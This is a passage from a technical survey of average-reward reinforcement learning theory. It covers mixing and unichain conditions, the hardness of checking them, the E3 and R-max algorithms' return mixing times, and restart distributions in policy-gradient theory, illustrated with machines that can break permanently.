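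In a finite process they do have one if every deterministic policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic. For each of these chains, some power of the transition matrix has only positive entries, and so do all higher powers. As there are finitely many deterministic policies, one power $m$ works for all of them, and some $\delta > 0$ lies below every entry of every one of these matrices. Now take any randomised policy $\pi$, and let $d$ be the deterministic policy that always takes $\pi$'s likeliest action. With $|A|$ actions, $\pi$ takes that action with probability at least $1/|A|$, so no entry of $P_\pi$ is smaller than the corresponding entry of $P_d$ divided by $|A|$. Multiplying $m$ such steps together gives

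$$P_\pi^m(s' \mid s) \ge \frac{\delta}{|A|^m} \quad \text{for all } s, s' \text{ and all } \pi.$$

This is an $m$-step minorization with a uniform $\nu$ and the same constant for every policy, so one bound on the mixing time holds for all of them. For a single irreducible and aperiodic chain, the *Lecture Notes* show how to compute valid constants from the number of states and a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, but they can be extremely small.

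The unichain condition does not give a uniform bound on mixing times, because it allows periodic policies. Lee and Ryu (2025) note this in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, citing an example in Martin Puterman's textbook on decision processes. In a process with two states and two actions, suppose "switch" always moves to the other state and "toss" moves there with probability ½. Every policy then has a single recurrent class containing both states, so the unichain condition holds. The policy that always switches is periodic and never mixes. A policy that tosses with probability $x$ at each step and otherwise switches does mix, but it takes about $0.69/x$ steps, or 693 steps for $x = 0.001$. This mixing time grows without limit as $x$ goes to 0, so no bound covers every policy.

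Periodicity is the only obstacle to the argument above. If every deterministic policy's chain is aperiodic and has one recurrent class, the argument still works, with one positive column in place of a matrix full of positive entries. *Achieving ε^{-2} Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes periodicity in a standard way, by using a "lazy" version of the process that stays where it is with probability ½ at every step and otherwise moves as before. This does not change the stationary distributions, the best gain or the optimal actions. It doesn't help when a policy has two recurrent classes, because pausing in one class never leads to the other.

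### The outcomes the conditions exclude

Suppose that under some policy the chain has two disjoint closed sets of states, meaning sets it cannot leave. If the chain starts in the first set, it has probability 0 of being outside that set after $m$ steps, so minorization requires $\nu$ to be 0 everywhere outside it. By the same argument, $\nu$ must be 0 everywhere outside the second set. Since the sets are disjoint, $\nu$ would be 0 everywhere, which is impossible for a probability distribution. A policy whose long-run behaviour depends on the starting state therefore violates the condition for every $m$ and every $\alpha > 0$.

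A single trap is compatible with minorization, but only in a particular form. Let $C$ be a set that no action can leave, and let the one-step condition hold for all actions. From inside $C$ every move stays inside, so $\nu$ must put all its weight on $C$. But $\nu$ is the same for every state, so for a state *outside* the trap

$$p(C \mid s,a) \ge \alpha\,\nu(C) = \alpha \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

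Under every policy, the system enters the trap with probability at least $\alpha$ at each step, so no policy can avoid it for more than $1/\alpha$ steps on average. Under the $m$-step version, the limit is $1/\alpha$ blocks of $m$ steps.

The unichain condition specifies no rate, but it also guarantees that every run ends in the trap $C$. Any policy has a recurrent class inside $C$, because a finite closed set always contains one, and the unichain condition allows no other. A policy's gain therefore depends only on how it behaves in $C$. If $C$ is a single state with a fixed reward, every policy's gain is that reward.

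A similar result holds even for dead ends that the agent can choose to leave. Suppose a state $z$ has one action that always keeps the agent there and others that lead away. In a unichain process, every policy must then keep returning to $z$ or remain in it. Otherwise, some policy would have a recurrent class without $z$, and changing its action in $z$ to "stay" would create a second recurrent class. This is why the machine with the optional repair is multichain.

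Irreducibility rules out traps, so every policy visits every state again and again, including the worst one. Arda and Eryilmaz prove that, in their setting, a single positive constant bounds every state's long-run share of time from below under every policy. They use this to limit how far the stationary distributions of two policies can differ. A one-step minorization makes the bound explicit, because $\mu = \mu P_\pi$ implies that each state's share is at least $\alpha\,\nu(s)$. In case A, the repairable machine is broken at least half the time under every policy.

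The weakly communicating condition allows policies with several recurrent classes, but it still rules out avoidable traps. It requires a main group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and all remaining states must be transient under every policy. A trap, meaning a set of states that no action can leave, must contain a recurrent class, and every recurrent class lies in the main group. The trap therefore contains the whole main group, so every policy ends up in it.

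Under each of these conditions, the agent's choices can affect when a permanent outcome arrives and how much reward the agent collects before then, but not whether the outcome arrives. The table illustrates this with numbers for the three machines, using the largest $\alpha$ that works for both careful and fast use.

| | Case A: repairable | Case B: certain, permanent breakdown | Case C: avoidable, permanent breakdown |
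|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step $\alpha$ | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| $\nu$ | half on working, half on broken | all on broken | none exists |
| Mixing bound $\ln 4/\alpha$ | 6,931 steps | 13,863 steps | none |
| Is breakdown permanent? | no | yes | yes |
| Can the operator avoid it? | no | no | yes |

In case B the bound equals the actual mixing time of careful use, because a carefully used machine breaks at a rate of exactly $0.0001$. In case A the bound is twice the largest actual mixing time. Lowering the breakdown rate of careful use to 0 turns case B into case C, where the operator's decision has a permanent effect and the process satisfies none of the conditions discussed here.

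In case C, if an operator uses the machine fast with probability $x$ at each step, the chain satisfies a minorization with $\alpha = 0.01x$ and all of $\nu$ on the broken state. Every positive policy, meaning one that gives each action some probability, is therefore uniformly ergodic. A theorem that assumes mixing only for the policies a learner follows while exploring can apply to this machine, but it applies because exploration is certain to break the machine eventually.

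### Checking the unichain condition

Whether a process is unichain depends on all its policies, and a process with 50 states and two actions in each has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{15}$. Lodewijk Kallenberg, who classified decision processes in 2002, asked whether the unichain condition could be checked in polynomial time. Tsitsiklis (2007) proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether some policy has two or more recurrent classes is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This holds even when the transition probabilities are known exactly, which a learner cannot count on.

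Tsitsiklis's proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a decision process. A 3SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "$x_2$ or not $x_4$ or $x_5$" and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. The process has two hubs, $a$ and $b$, and each trip from a hub takes three steps and ends at one of the two. Each variable has two states, "true" and "false", and in each state the policy decides whether to go to $a$ or $b$. From $b$, the process draws a variable at random and the policy picks one of its two states. From $a$, the process randomly draws either a variable, where the policy makes the same choice, or a clause, where the policy picks one of the clause's three terms and moves to the matching state.

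A policy has two recurrent classes only if every trip from $a$ returns to $a$ and every trip from $b$ returns to $b$. Each variable must then have one state that leads to $a$ and one that leads to $b$, and the one that leads to $a$ gives the variable's truth value. Each clause must have a term whose state leads to $a$, meaning a true term. So some policy has two recurrent classes exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause.

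Avoidable traps, by contrast, can be detected quickly, because whether a process is weakly communicating depends only on which states can be reached from which, and standard graph algorithms can check that. A process that fails this test is multichain. Feinberg and Yang observe in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* that removing the transient states from a process that passes leaves a communicating process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The hard instances are therefore all environments without traps, where it is difficult to determine whether some policy creates two separate groups of states, each of which the agent can't leave.

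Feinberg and Yang also show why a map of possible moves is not enough to determine whether a process is unichain. Their example has four states with three actions in each. In one version, each action leads to a definite other state, and a policy can alternate between states 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, depending on the start. In the other version, each action leads to one of two other states with probability ½ each. Every recurrent class then contains at least three of the four states, so there cannot be two such classes. Both versions have the same map of possible moves, but only the second is unichain.

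Some special cases are tractable. For deterministic processes, where the unichain condition only requires any two loops to share a state, Feinberg and Yang cite a polynomial algorithm by McCuaig. Their own method works if some state $i$ is recurrent under every policy, or if some action in $i$ keeps the process there forever. In every other state, it deletes each action that might lead to $i$. It then repeats the deletion, treating any state with no actions left as another forbidden destination. The remaining states are those from which a policy can avoid $i$ forever, and the process is unichain exactly when there are none.

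Let $i$ be the broken state of the machine. In case B, both careful and fast use might break the machine, so the method removes both actions and then the working state, and the process is unichain. In case C, careful use is not removed, so the working state remains and the process is multichain. The method depends only on which probabilities are zero, but a learner cannot be sure even of that.

*Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes the unichain condition as not straightforward to ensure in practice. Tsitsiklis instead recommends the weakly communicating condition, which he calls "weak accessibility". It is easy to check and more general, and he proves that it is very nearly necessary for the best gain to be the same from every start. If it fails, the best gains from different starts can agree only by numerical coincidence. In case C, a broken machine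 would have to earn exactly 0.8 a step, the same as a working one under careful use. A theory that requires one best gain for all starts therefore has to exclude problems with avoidable traps, whichever condition it adopts. Tsitsiklis does find the unichain condition useful in problems with constraints, such as a cap on average energy use. There it guarantees an optimal policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, while without it the optimal policy may have to change over time.

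### Queues and inventories

Control theorists had good reason to adopt these conditions, because many of the systems they studied do return to a particular state whatever the operator does. Feinberg and Yang note that queues and inventories typically have a state that is recurrent under all policies, either the empty buffer or the full one. Their method needs only such a state, so it is also easy to determine whether these systems are unichain.

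An operator chooses between service speeds for a queue with room for ten customers. If, at every speed, a nonempty queue gets one shorter with probability at least 0.3 per step, and an empty queue stays empty with at least that probability, then from any length and under any policy, the queue is empty ten steps later with probability at least $0.3^{10}$, about 0.000006. This is a ten-step minorization for all policies, with $\nu$ on the empty state. The bound is crude, and the queue may settle much faster than it suggests. The assumption is a mild restriction here because the queue routinely empties, which wipes out the effect of earlier decisions, whereas in case B the state that all policies share is the wreck.

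If the operator may stop service, the queue no longer has to empty, but customers keep arriving and fill the buffer. If the operator may both stop service and turn all customers away, any queue length can become permanent and the process is multichain. It is still weakly communicating, because the operator can always resume service and admissions.

Chen and colleagues make a separate assumption that some common state is reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy, a condition they place between irreducible and unichain. In a finite process, this gives a single bound on the expected time to reach that state from any start under any policy. In Case B, the broken state is the common state and the bound is 10,000 steps. Feinberg and Huang, in *Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Transient and Average-Cost MDPs*, assume such a bound directly and obtain linear programs whose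 solution time does not depend on the size of the input numbers.

Uniform ergodicity fails for queues without a size limit. Federgruen, Hordijk and Tijms (1979), in *Denumerable State Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Costs, Average Cost Criterion*, instead assume a single recurrent class and, roughly, a finite set of states to which the process returns in finite expected time under every policy. This covers systems that no operator can destabilise, but in practice an operator often can, by serving too slowly. Wang and colleagues justify mixing assumptions more cautiously, on the grounds that in many applications a good policy has to be stable. They therefore also analyse the case where only one optimal policy mixes.

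Cavazos-Cadena, in *Solution to the Optimality Equation in a Class of Markov Decision Chains*, also requires only one policy, not all, to make the whole state space a single recurrent class with a stationary distribution. The cost must also exceed any given number in all but finitely many states. The model can then include a policy that lets the queue grow forever. That policy has infinite average cost, so we can compare it with the others and reject it. Cases B and C still fail this condition, because no policy repairs the machine.

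## 1998 to 2003: the return mixing time in the E3 algorithm

Until the late 1990s, convergence theorems for learning in general decision processes described only the limit of infinitely many steps. Q-learning, for example, converges to the optimal values if the learner keeps visiting every state forever, but the theorem provides no method for doing that and no bound on how long the learner will do badly in the meantime. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002; preprint January 1998) addressed both problems with the E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") algorithm. The number of steps E3 needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It learns in one uninterrupted run, whereas the closest earlier work, by Fiechter, gave the learner a "reset" button. The bound contains a mixing time that differs from $t_{\text{mix}}$ and that only some policies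 have to satisfy.

### A chain that no learner can hurry

Kearns and Singh justify the parameter with a chain so simple that there is nothing to learn. It has two states and a single action. State 0 pays nothing, and at each step the chain leaves it with probability $\Delta$ for state 1, which pays $R$ forever. The gain is $R$ from either state. But from state 0, the expected average over the first $T$ steps falls short of the gain by

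$$R\,\frac{1-(1-\Delta)^T}{\Delta T}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, this shortfall takes 1,000 steps to drop to 0.1, and no algorithm can make it drop faster. Any guarantee that holds after a finite number of steps must therefore allow for the time the target policy itself takes to reduce the shortfall.

Policies are also hard to compare over a finite number of steps. One may take many steps to reach a remote state with high reward, while another collects modest rewards from the start. Kearns and Singh call such policies "simply incomparable". They argue that the best they could hope for was an algorithm that does about as well as any given policy in an amount of time comparable to that policy's mixing time.

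### The ε-return mixing time

Let $U^\pi(s,T)$ be the expected average reward of policy $\pi$ over its first $T$ steps from state $s$, and let $U^\pi$ be its gain. The ε-return mixing time of $\pi$ is the smallest $T$ such that

$$|U^\pi(s,T') - U^\pi| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } T' \ge T \text{ and all } s.$$

The definition depends on rewards, not on the chain's distribution over states. A policy that quickly settles into a group of states with equal rewards but spreads slowly within it has a short return mixing time and a long ordinary one. Periodic chains are an extreme case because they never mix. For example, a machine that alternates between working (reward 1) and broken (reward 0) has a return mixing time of 4 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

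Lemma 1 of the paper gives a bound in the other direction. Suppose that from step $T$ on, each state's probability is within $\varepsilon/(N R_{\max})$ of its stationary value, where $N$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest expected payoff. Then the ε-return mixing time is at most $3TR_{\max}/\varepsilon$. Kearns and Singh omit the proof, which is short. After step $T$, the state distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon/(2R_{\max})$ of the stationary one, so the expected payoff per step is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the gain. The first $T$ steps can each be off by $R_{\max}$, but they contribute at most $\varepsilon/3$ to an average over $3TR_{\max}/\varepsilon$ steps or more, so the total error is at most $5\varepsilon/6$.

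The factor $1/\varepsilon$ in the lemma is there because an average over the whole run still includes the early steps, even after the chain has forgotten them. This can make the return mixing time much longer than $t_{\text{mix}}$. In case B, where breakdown is certain and permanent, fast use has a mixing time of 138 steps. Its average return, however, needs 1,000 steps to come within 0.1 of its gain of 0. Howard's equation for relative values gives the general relation. Summed over $T$ steps, it becomes

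$$T\,U^\pi(s,T) = T\,U^\pi + h(s) - \mathbb{E}[h(s_T)],$$

so the average is off by at most the span of the bias divided by $T$, and the ε-return mixing time is at most the span divided by $\varepsilon$, rounded up. For fast use in case B, the span is 100, which gives exactly the 1,000 steps. For careful use the span is 8,000, and the return mixing time is just under 80,000.

The careful policy has the longer return mixing time because the machine lasts longer under it. The definition is two-sided, so a policy that earns more than its gain for a long time counts as slow to mix, just like one that earns less.

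### The policies that E3 competes with

Kearns and Singh define $\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}$ as the class of policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most $T$. They consider deterministic policies and, for most of the paper, unichain processes. E3's target, $\text{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})$, is the highest gain of any policy in the class. They prove in their main theorem that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, E3 earns an actual average reward above $\text{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}) - \varepsilon$ after a number of steps polynomial in $N$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $R_{\max}$.

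$T$ is therefore a property of the policy that E3 competes with. Other policies may take far longer to settle, or never settle, without affecting the bound, because they are not in the class that E3 competes with. To compete with the best policy, $T$ only needs to be as large as that policy's return mixing time. Much later work instead uses the largest mixing time of any policy, as *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) does. *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (2021) calls such an assumption potentially restrictive and asks whether the mixing time of the optimal policy would be enough.

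In case A, where a broken machine eventually works again, the target rises with $T$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, fast use enters the class at about $T = 980$ and careful use at about $T = 19{,}600$. Between these values, the target is 0.0099, the gain of fast use. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ makes it negative, so any behaviour meets the guarantee. Above 19,600, the target is 0.4 and the learner has to average more than 0.3.

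In case B, the class is empty until $T = 1{,}000$, when fast use enters. Careful use joins it near 80,000. Between those values, the theorem compares E3 only with fast use, which wrecks the machine a hundred times sooner than careful use. Adding careful use does not change the guarantee, because its gain is also 0 and the long-run average ignores finite losses. Case B is unichain, so the main theorem covers it. At every $T$ from 1,000 upwards, the theorem guarantees an average above $-0.1$, which holds even if the machine breaks on the first day.

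### Known states and the partial model

E3 models only the parts of the environment it has visited often. In any other state, it performs what Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering, taking the action it has tried least often there. It records the payoffs and how often each action leads to each next state. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, the state becomes "known" and balanced wandering stops there. If $m$ visits make a state known, a run in an environment with $N$ states contains at most $Nm$ steps of balanced wandering.

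The known states form a smaller decision process, the known-state model. It keeps the transitions between known states and redirects all others to one extra state that represents everything unknown. The agent can never leave this state and receives no reward there. E3 has only estimates of this model, so their precision matters.

By the simulation lemma, if every estimated payoff and transition probability is within about $(\varepsilon/(N T R_{\max}))^2$ of the truth, then the $T$-step average of any policy in the comparison class (strictly, the class for $\varepsilon/2$) is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. To prove it, Kearns and Singh call a transition small if its probability is at most some threshold $\beta$. Each state has at most $N$ small transitions, so a run of $T$ steps takes one with probability at most $\beta N T$, and such paths contribute little to the average. On all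 other paths, an estimation error of $\alpha$ changes each transition probability by a factor between $1-\alpha/\beta$ and $1+\alpha/\beta$. Over $T$ steps these factors compound to at most $(1+\alpha/\beta)^T$. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\alpha}$ keeps both kinds of error small when $\alpha$ has the stated size.

Estimating a probability to within $\alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha^2$ samples. This is why the number of visits that make a state known contains a fourth power:

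$$m_{\text{known}} = O\!\left(\Big(\frac{N T R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^4 \text{Var}_{\max} \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\text{Var}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the payoffs in any state.

### Explore or exploit

When E3 is in a known state, it must choose between collecting reward and looking for new information. The explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that at least one of these is worthwhile. For any known state and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, either some policy in the known-state model has a $T$-step average reward within $\alpha$ of the best possible in the true environment, or some policy reaches an unknown state within $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

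The proof takes the policy that is best over the next $T$ steps in the true environment. The known-state model reproduces exactly the paths that stay among known states. If the policy's average reward in the model is more than $\alpha$ below its true average, the missing reward must come from paths that leave the known states. No path averages more than $R_{\max}$, so the paths that leave must have a total probability of at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

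E3 finds out which possibility holds by planning twice on its estimated model, each time using value iteration from step $T$ back to step 1, which takes about $N^2T$ operations. The first plan uses the real payoffs, with 0 for the extra state, and gives the best exploitation policy. The second uses a payoff of $R_{\max}$ for the extra state and 0 for all others, and gives the exploration policy, the one most likely to reach an unknown state. If the exploitation policy's average is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target, E3 follows it for $T$ steps. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy, which has a chance of at least $\varepsilon/(2R_{\max})$ of reaching an unknown state. On reaching one, E3 returns to balanced wandering.

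MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9*, which presents the discounted version in terms of costs, gives the extra state the largest possible cost. The exploitation plan again treats the unknown as the worst possible outcome, so it earns at least as much in reality as in the exact known-state model.

In case B, E3 starts with a working machine and alternates between careful and fast use, because balanced wandering always picks the less tried action. The machine breaks after about 200 steps on average, long before the working state becomes known. After that, E3 visits only the broken state, which eventually becomes known. No policy can reach an unknown state from there, so by the lemma exploitation must be nearly optimal, and it is, because the best $T$-step average from a broken machine is 0. E3 therefore meets its guarantee even though the machine stays broken forever.

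### Why the definition covers every starting state

E3 exploits in blocks of $T$ steps, and each block starts wherever the last one ended, so the proof needs the condition in the definition to hold for all $s$. From every state, a policy in the comparison class averages at least its gain minus $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, and the best $T$-step plan does at least as well. Every exploitation block therefore earns nearly the target, wherever it starts.

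The plan gives no value to anything that happens after step $T$, so even a perfect model would not keep E3 from breaking the machine in case C, where careful use never breaks it and a breakdown is permanent. Careful use is better until 23 steps remain in a block. From then on fast use is better, because the expected loss from a breakdown within the block is less than the extra 0.2 a step. E3 would therefore run the machine fast for the last 23 steps of each block and break it with a probability of about one in five per block. In case A the machine would work again later and the guarantee would still hold, but in case C the income would stop permanently.

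### The size of the bound

Kearns and Singh allow for three kinds of failure and give each a probability of at most $\delta/3$. The model of some known state may be poor, repeated exploration may fail to reach enough unknown states, or the actual rewards from exploitation may fall below their expected value. Altogether, the number of steps is

$$O\!\left(N T \Big(\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2 \log\frac{N}{\delta}\; m_{\text{known}}\right),$$

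and the computing time is larger by a factor of $N^2$. Substituting $m_{\text{known}}$ gives the fifth power of both $N$ and $T$, and the sixth power of $1/\varepsilon$. For case A with $T = 20{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the main factors multiply to about $10^{29}$ steps, leaving out constants, logarithms and the variance. Kearns and Singh say that they made no serious attempt to reduce the bounds and that these are far too large to claim practical relevance directly. The result mattered because the bound was polynomial at all.

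### Running without knowing T

The basic version of E3 takes $T$ and the target as inputs. Kearns and Singh remove the need for the target by reversing the order of the two calculations. The algorithm computes the exploration policy first and follows it as long as its chance of reaching an unknown state exceeds $\varepsilon/(2R_{\max})$. It exploits only when the chance is lower, because the lemma then guarantees that exploitation is nearly optimal.

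This version explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits. Kearns and Singh suggest that a practical variant might explore with a probability that falls over time, such as $1/t$ at step $t$. That would raise the early rewards, but it would not save the machine in case C if the variant still tries both actions often enough to make the working state known.

To remove $T$, they run the algorithm for $T = 1$, then for $T = 2$, then for $T = 3$, and so on. If the version for a given $T$ takes $P(T)$ steps, with $P$ a polynomial, then the run for that $T$ is over after at most

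$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(t) \le T\,P(T)$$

steps, which is still polynomial in $T$. The learner then has to continue for long enough that the good blocks outweigh the poor ones before them. The resulting guarantee holds for every $T$ at the same time. After polynomially many steps in $T$, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that mixes within $T$, and nobody has to supply a mixing time in advance.

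The procedure does not show which $T$ was large enough. In case A, the runs pass $T = 980$ and later $T = 19{,}600$ with no sign that the guarantee has changed from worthless to useful. To know when the average must exceed 0.3, a user still needs the return mixing time of careful use, and therefore the breakdown and repair rates.

### Recovering from "youthful mistakes"

Exploration gives up reward, and the proof has to account for this. Kearns and Singh point out that without discounting, a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes", because early losses count for less and less in its average reward. The proof requires the number of exploitation blocks to exceed the number of exploration blocks by a factor of order $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, so that the poor early blocks lower the average only slightly.

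The averaging argument needs the later blocks to be good, whatever the learner did before. In case A they are, because the machine returns to work after 10,000 steps on average. In case B the machine never returns to work, so the later blocks earn nothing, and the learner "recovers" only because the target is also zero. The argument is valid in both cases.

Early losses keep their weight under discounting, so Kearns and Singh set a weaker goal for the discounted version of E3. It halts in some state and outputs a policy whose discounted return *from that state* is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In case C with $\gamma = 0.9999$, the best discounted return is 8,000 if the machine is working and 0 if it is broken. E3 can meet this goal even if it halts with the machine broken, as long as its policy is optimal from then on.

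Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, noted this weakness and proposed a stronger requirement. They compute the optimal discounted value of each state that the learner visits, and require the average of these values to be close to the average under the optimal policy's stationary distribution. A learner can no longer stop in a poor state if the optimal policy would eventually leave it for a better one. They suspect that the original E3 already meets this requirement. But in case B, the optimal policy also ends up with a broken machine, so its stationary distribution puts all its weight on a state of value 0, and every learner meets the requirement. Jabbari and colleagues also assume a unichain process, which excludes case C.

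### The lowest gain over all starting states

Kearns and Singh turn to multichain processes in Section 7 of their paper. A policy there may have no single gain for the learner to compete with. They mention one way out, which is to adopt the weaker goal from the discounted case: after polynomially many steps, the learner should have a nearly optimal policy for whatever state it is in. Their other solution changes two definitions. The ε-return mixing time now measures how fast the average from each state approaches the gain from *that* state, and the target becomes

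$$\text{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi^{T,\varepsilon}} \; \min_{s}\, U^\pi(s).$$

Each policy is thus evaluated by its lowest gain over all starting states. Kearns and Singh state that, with this change, all their undiscounted results extend to arbitrary decision processes.

In case C, careful use earns 0.8 a step from a working machine and 0 from a broken one. These averages are exact from the first step, so careful use is in the comparison class at $T = 1$. But its lowest gain is 0, and fast use also has a gain of 0, so the target is 0 for every $T$, even if the learner starts with a working machine. The guarantee is again an average above $-\varepsilon$, which the learner can meet by breaking the machine at once.

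A single trap has this effect on a process of any size. If the trap gives no reward, every policy's lowest gain is 0, so the target is 0 even if a policy could earn reward forever in the other states.

This problem with the definition does not arise when the agent can undo its mistakes. On the machine with the optional one-step repair, the policy "use carefully, always repair" has a long-run average reward of 0.8 per step from either state. Its return mixing time at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 8 steps, so the target is 0.8 for all $T \ge 8$. E3's guarantee is useful here even though the process is still multichain.

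### R-max keeps the parameter

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced E3's two calculations with one. The algorithm starts from a fictitious model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it forever. It always follows the best $T$-step policy in this model and corrects the entry for an action once it has tried that action often enough. Because the model assigns untried actions the maximum reward, the algorithm either gets a nearly optimal reward or discovers something new, without explicitly choosing between the two. The method also covers games against an opponent, where a learner cannot freely choose to explore.

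R-max takes the ε-return mixing time of an optimal policy as an input, and Brafman and Tennenholtz call it the "central parameter" of their analysis. They credit it to Kearns and Singh and, like them, avoid needing it as an input by trying $T = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. They note that this sequence never stops, so the candidate $T$ eventually becomes exponentially large compared with the true value, and planning then takes exponential time, as it also does in E3. They do not consider this serious, because it happens only after exponentially many steps of nearly optimal behaviour.

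Their definition differs from E3's in one respect, requiring only that the average return from every start stay above the gain minus $\varepsilon$, with no upper limit. They define each policy's gain from the outset as the lowest over all starting states. The table gives the return mixing times for the three machines at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ under this definition and under E3's definitions.

| | Case A: repairable | Case B: certain, permanent breakdown | Case C: avoidable, permanent breakdown |
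|---|---|---|---|
| Careful use, E3 | about 19,600 | about 80,000 | 1 |
| Fast use, E3 | about 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Careful use, R-max | about 19,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast use, R-max | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest target over all $T$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under R-max's definition, the mixing time measures how long a policy's average reward takes to reach a target set by its gain. Every policy in cases B and C has a gain of 0 and non-negative rewards, so it mixes in a single step.

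R-max also comes with an explicit sample size. With $k$ actions per state, each entry needs

$$K_1 = \max\!\left(\Big\lceil\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil^3,\; \Big\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\Big\rceil\right) + 1$$

trials. The power is three instead of E3's four, helped by a sharper simulation lemma. For the two-state machine at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and any ordinary $\delta$, this is 512,001 trials of each action even at $T = 1$. In case B, a carefully used machine lasts 10,000 steps on average, so R-max almost certainly never completes its entry for the working state. Brafman and Tennenholtz themselves doubted the practical value of such guarantees, since realistic environments are likely to have many states and a large mixing time. Better use of the structure of the state space could help with the number of states. They saw no direct remedy for the mixing time, which comes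 from the randomness of the environment and not from the learning.

### Is the lowest gain a fair target?

Brafman and Tennenholtz argued that counting only the lowest gain is "the only reasonable choice", anticipating the objection that it makes the task too easy. Suppose learning starts in a state where one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge could identify the right action only by trying the others and comparing, which requires returning to the first state many times. So it can learn to behave well only in states that it can sample repeatedly. They concluded that their results are mainly interesting for irreducible games, in which the players can get from every state to every other under any pair of fixed strategies.

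In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, a follow-up on agents with a common goal, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) restrict their theorem to irreducible processes. They see "little point" in theoretical discussions of learning outside this class, because an agent's initial choices there "can have irreversible consequences", and an agent that knows nothing about the environment can't be expected to choose correctly.

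Case C illustrates the impossibility. A learner that does not know which way of using the machine is dangerous sees fast use earn 1 and careful use earn 0.8, and it can discover the danger only by breaking the machine. After 100 fast steps, there is a 63% chance that the machine has already broken. No algorithm can guarantee an average near 0.8 here and also do well in the environment where fast use is harmless.

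Different learners may still need different targets. A learner that tries fast use ten times and then uses the machine carefully forever keeps it working with probability 0.90, so its expected long-run average reward is 0.72. A learner that keeps testing both actions ends up with an average of 0. However, the cautious learner gives up 0.2 a step in environments where fast use is harmless. Choosing between the two means weighing the risk of breaking the machine against the risk of losing that reward, and a target of 0 gives no reason to prefer either learner.

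## 2002 to 2022: distribution mismatch and restart distributions in policy-gradient theory

E3 has to learn in one uninterrupted run, so in case C, where breakdown is avoidable but permanent, it cannot start again with a new machine. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), published the same year as the journal version of E3, instead gives the learner a restart distribution $\mu$, a fixed distribution over states from which it can begin a new trajectory at any time. Kakade and Langford describe this as weaker than a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action, but much stronger than "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows a single trajectory and cannot go back. In policy-gradient theory for discounted rewards, restarts came to serve the purpose that mixing assumptions serve for the average reward.

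### Gradients follow the states a policy visits

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the discounted return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $V^\pi(\mu)$ for its average over starting states drawn from $\mu$. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ once in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is what that one deviation gains or loses. The discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state is

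$$d_\mu^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0 \sim \mu, \pi).$$

If the action probabilities themselves are the adjustable parameters, the gradient of the return is

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d_\mu^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so it barely changes the policy's behaviour in rarely visited states, however bad that behaviour is.

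Kakade and Langford give two examples of policy-gradient methods learning slowly because the policy rarely visits some states. In the first, an agent must reach a goal at the right end of a row of $n$ states, but two of its three actions move it left. If it picks actions at random, it needs $3(2^n - n - 1)$ steps on average to reach the goal, which is about $10^{15}$ for $n = 50$. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. The second example has two states, $i$ and $j$, and a policy that initially spends 80% of its time in $i$. Gradient ascent first makes the agent stay in $i$ more often, so it visits $j$ less and learns more slowly there. The share of time in $j$ falls from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays on a plateau for millions of time units.

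### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford explain these failures with an identity that much of the later theory uses. For any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi'}(\mu) - V^{\pi}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\mu^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a).$$

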